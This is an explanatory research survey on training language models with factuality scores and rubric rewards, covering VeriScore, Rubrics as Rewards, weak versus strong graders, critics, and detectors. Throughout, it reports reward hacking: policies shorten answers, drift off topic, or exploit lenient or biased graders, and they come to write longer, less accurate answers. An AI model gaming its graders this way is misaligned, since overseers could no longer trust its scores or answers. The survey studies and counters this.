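FActScore measures precision, not how much an answer leaves out. A biography that says only that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris scores 1. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining to answer.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a score from VeriScore as the reward in GRPO. VeriScore extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks them up with Google Search. They cut the evaluation time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel.

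They report that a policy can exploit such a reward in two ways, by writing short answers with few claims or by writing about something easier. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one policy replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their remedy was a reward with three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,].$$

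Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the search results support, so the first term is roughly precision. The second term rewards detail, and the third adds $\mu$ if the original model judges the new answer better than one of its own. With $\mu=0.1$, winning that comparison raises the reward as much as about ten percentage points of precision, so a very precise answer that strays from the question can still score higher.

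The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answer was better than the original model's, and the table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
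| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The policy with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found general statements in its answers that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by a few points and raised the win rate above 50%. Their main model uses only precision and relevance and gives no weight to detail.

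Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, so the table doesn't show the other form of cheating. The extra 1 in the denominator may be the reason, because it lowers the scores of very short answers the most. One correct claim out of one scores only 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.91. Chen and colleagues describe the 1 only as a guard against dividing by zero. Supported claims did fall in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. They dropped from 23.5 to 17.5, while precision rose to 55.9%.

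These results all come from automatic evaluators, because checking long answers by hand was too expensive. VeriScore produced both the training reward and the final precision figures, though it used a different language model for each. GPT-4o's verdicts are more independent, and they don't seem to reflect a simple preference for length, since the policy in the last row made the most claims and still lost more often than it won. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar safeguards, adding a general reward model's score and a length penalty to its reward for factual accuracy.

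### Adding up criteria

A rubric extends the idea beyond facts. It lists what a good answer to one particular question should do, and a language model checks each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight.

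One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Three of its seven criteria are that the answer should recommend about 150 mEq (essential, weight 1.0), explain why a partial correction is safer at first (important, 0.7), and note that the patient's base deficit indicates severe acidosis (optional, 0.3). On these three alone, an answer that meets the first two scores $1.7/2.0=0.85$. An answer that gives only the right dose scores 0.5, and so does one that gets the dose wrong but meets the other two criteria. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that misses an essential item is invalid, but a weighted sum can still give it partial credit.

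Gunjal and colleagues compared this sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gives after reading all the criteria. The single rating worked better overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

The best version improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric. HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in this comparison, so some of that gain may reflect GPT-4o-mini's grading biases. A smaller experiment, which trained on HealthBench's own questions, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

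| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9% comes from showing the judge a reference answer, and the rest comes from turning that reference into a rubric.

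Rubrics also made judges of every size better at telling a clinician-approved answer from a worse one. A model had produced the worse answers by introducing faults into copies of the good ones. Gunjal and colleagues describe the improvement as closer alignment with human preferences, but detecting these faults is easier than predicting which of two independent answers people would choose.

Graders can disagree even about whether an answer meets a single criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares Gemma-4-31B's verdicts on HealthBench criteria with physicians' labels in 29,511 cases. The model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against each other's.

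### A weak grader and a strong one

Gunjal also co-authored the most detailed study of how these rewards fail, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Its four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, two on medical questions and two on science. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Everything else was the same, including the machine-written rubrics.

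A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers by the same rubrics. The panel was not used in training. To test how well it could replace human graders, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field.

| Grader | Agreement with the panel, medicine | Agreement with the panel, science | Macro-F1 against experts, medicine | Macro-F1 against experts, science |
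|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 95.3–97.2% | 95.8–96.9% | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The agreement columns compare each panel member with the other two. The strong grader matches the experts as well as the panel members do, so the panel isn't clearly a better judge of a criterion. The weak grader is four to seven points behind. The experts labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their verdicts don't show how well any of these graders judges a policy trained against one of them.

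Most of the weak grader's errors gave undeserved credit, as with the answer checkers that accept wrong answers. In science, 19.8% of all its verdicts wrongly gave credit for a criterion and 4.4% wrongly denied it.

To follow such errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they look at the criteria that the grader now marks as met but didn't at the previous check, and calculate what share of them the whole panel rejects:

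$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}.$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the credit for criterion $k$ is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. If the new credits have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the panel rejects only the second, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It showed no upward trend under the strong grader, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In medicine, the rate rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

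The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that training had made the policy worse than it was at the start. The panel's average score for the weakly graded medical policy still rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. Some of the increase in the rate may also come from how it is defined. Once real improvement slows, fewer of the new credits are deserved, so the share of errors rises even if the grader makes no more of them than before. But this effect can't explain why the weak grader's own score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

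HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern, which resembles the over-optimisation curves for reward models. The weakly graded policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The strongly graded policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

The undeserved credits came in three kinds of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For instance, it named two symptoms where the rubric asked for three.
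- In 34.6% the grader treated something as stated when the answer had only implied it or had left out a required explanation.
- In 29.4% the grader accepted a related idea, or a general mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of the total for both. Language models sorted the 53,447 cases, so the exact shares are uncertain.

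Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They give the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Moya and colleagues prove that a training record can't always reveal wrong answers, which suggests that this pattern is useful but not guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

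### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger grader can only fix errors in applying the criteria. In the bicarbonate example, a grader might give an answer credit for explaining partial correction when it only recommends 150 mEq, and a better grader would catch that. But if an answer meets all the criteria and also invents a drug interaction, even a perfect grader will give it full marks unless a criterion covers invented interactions.

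Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this second problem with the medical model trained under the strong grader. The three panel models compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. These are the average ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

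| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The makeup of the rubrics may explain the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carry 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, but they met a slightly smaller share of the second. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and don't prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline.

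Writing more negative criteria may not easily solve this problem. Although a rubric can list the facts an answer needs, nobody can list every way an answer could be misleading or long-winded. In Gunjal's experiments, removing the criteria about common mistakes left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, perhaps because the model that wrote them couldn't predict which mistakes the policy would make.

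In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training under the weak grader and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Better grading removed more than half of the decline but not all of it, so both problems contributed.

The size of the reversal also depends on the judges' instructions. The judges had no rubric for the particular question, but they were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it directly penalizes the kind of answer the policy had learned to write.

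On HealthBench's questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content. But those rubrics can't have affected the ratings, because the policy hadn't trained on them and the ratings were given without any rubric. Length is a more likely reason, since the policy's answers grew by two-thirds on these questions instead of nearly tripling.

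The panel consists of language models, so the study shows disagreement among graders more directly than disagreement with people. The panel members agree with one another on more than 95% of criteria but reach a macro-F1 of only about 80 against experts. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests the models may share errors. No person compared the trained policy's answers with the original policy's, but people in the PrefBERT study gave low ratings to 700-word answers from a policy that had learned to write at length. Their ratings make the verdict the panel reached without the rubric believable.

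### Critics and rubrics that change during training

With a fixed list of criteria, the policy's target stays the same throughout training. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a critic, a second language model that looks for the weakest point in each answer. For a biography, the critic picks out one claim that is probably wrong, and FActScore checks it. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy 0 if the claim is wrong, and the reverse if it is correct. Both models train on these rewards, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses.

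The reasoning behind this is that an answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{all criteria met}]=\min_{c}\,R(x,y,c),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $c$. A good critic finds that criterion without checking the others. On eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, this method reached a FActScore of 0.889 with 76,800 checks. Checking every fact, as Tian and colleagues did, reached 0.867 with 438,949. The original model scored 0.653. Since FActScore supplied the verdicts in training and in the test, neither result shows how many of FActScore's own errors the policies had learned to exploit. The critic could also earn rewards by pointing to true facts that FActScore wrongly rejects.

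Other researchers keep the rubric but revise it as the policy changes. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compare answers from the current policy and a reference policy, and add criteria based on the differences. This improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. *CARE* (2026) likens such updates to collecting fresh human labels for a reward model, and distinguishes criteria that contain loopholes from behaviour that no criterion covers. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to rewrite and reweight criteria while preserving the original rubric's intent. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training, when the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit them.

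*Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a simpler approach and leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the policy can't rely on any single criterion that the grader misjudges. Faults that no criterion mentions still go unpenalised, so this method probably helps more with grading errors than with gaps in the rubric.

Another option is to detect reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces an automatic detector and a testbed that plants known biases in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases, the earliest after 68 steps and the latest after 478. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. An auditing agent identified all six runs in which hacking had occurred.
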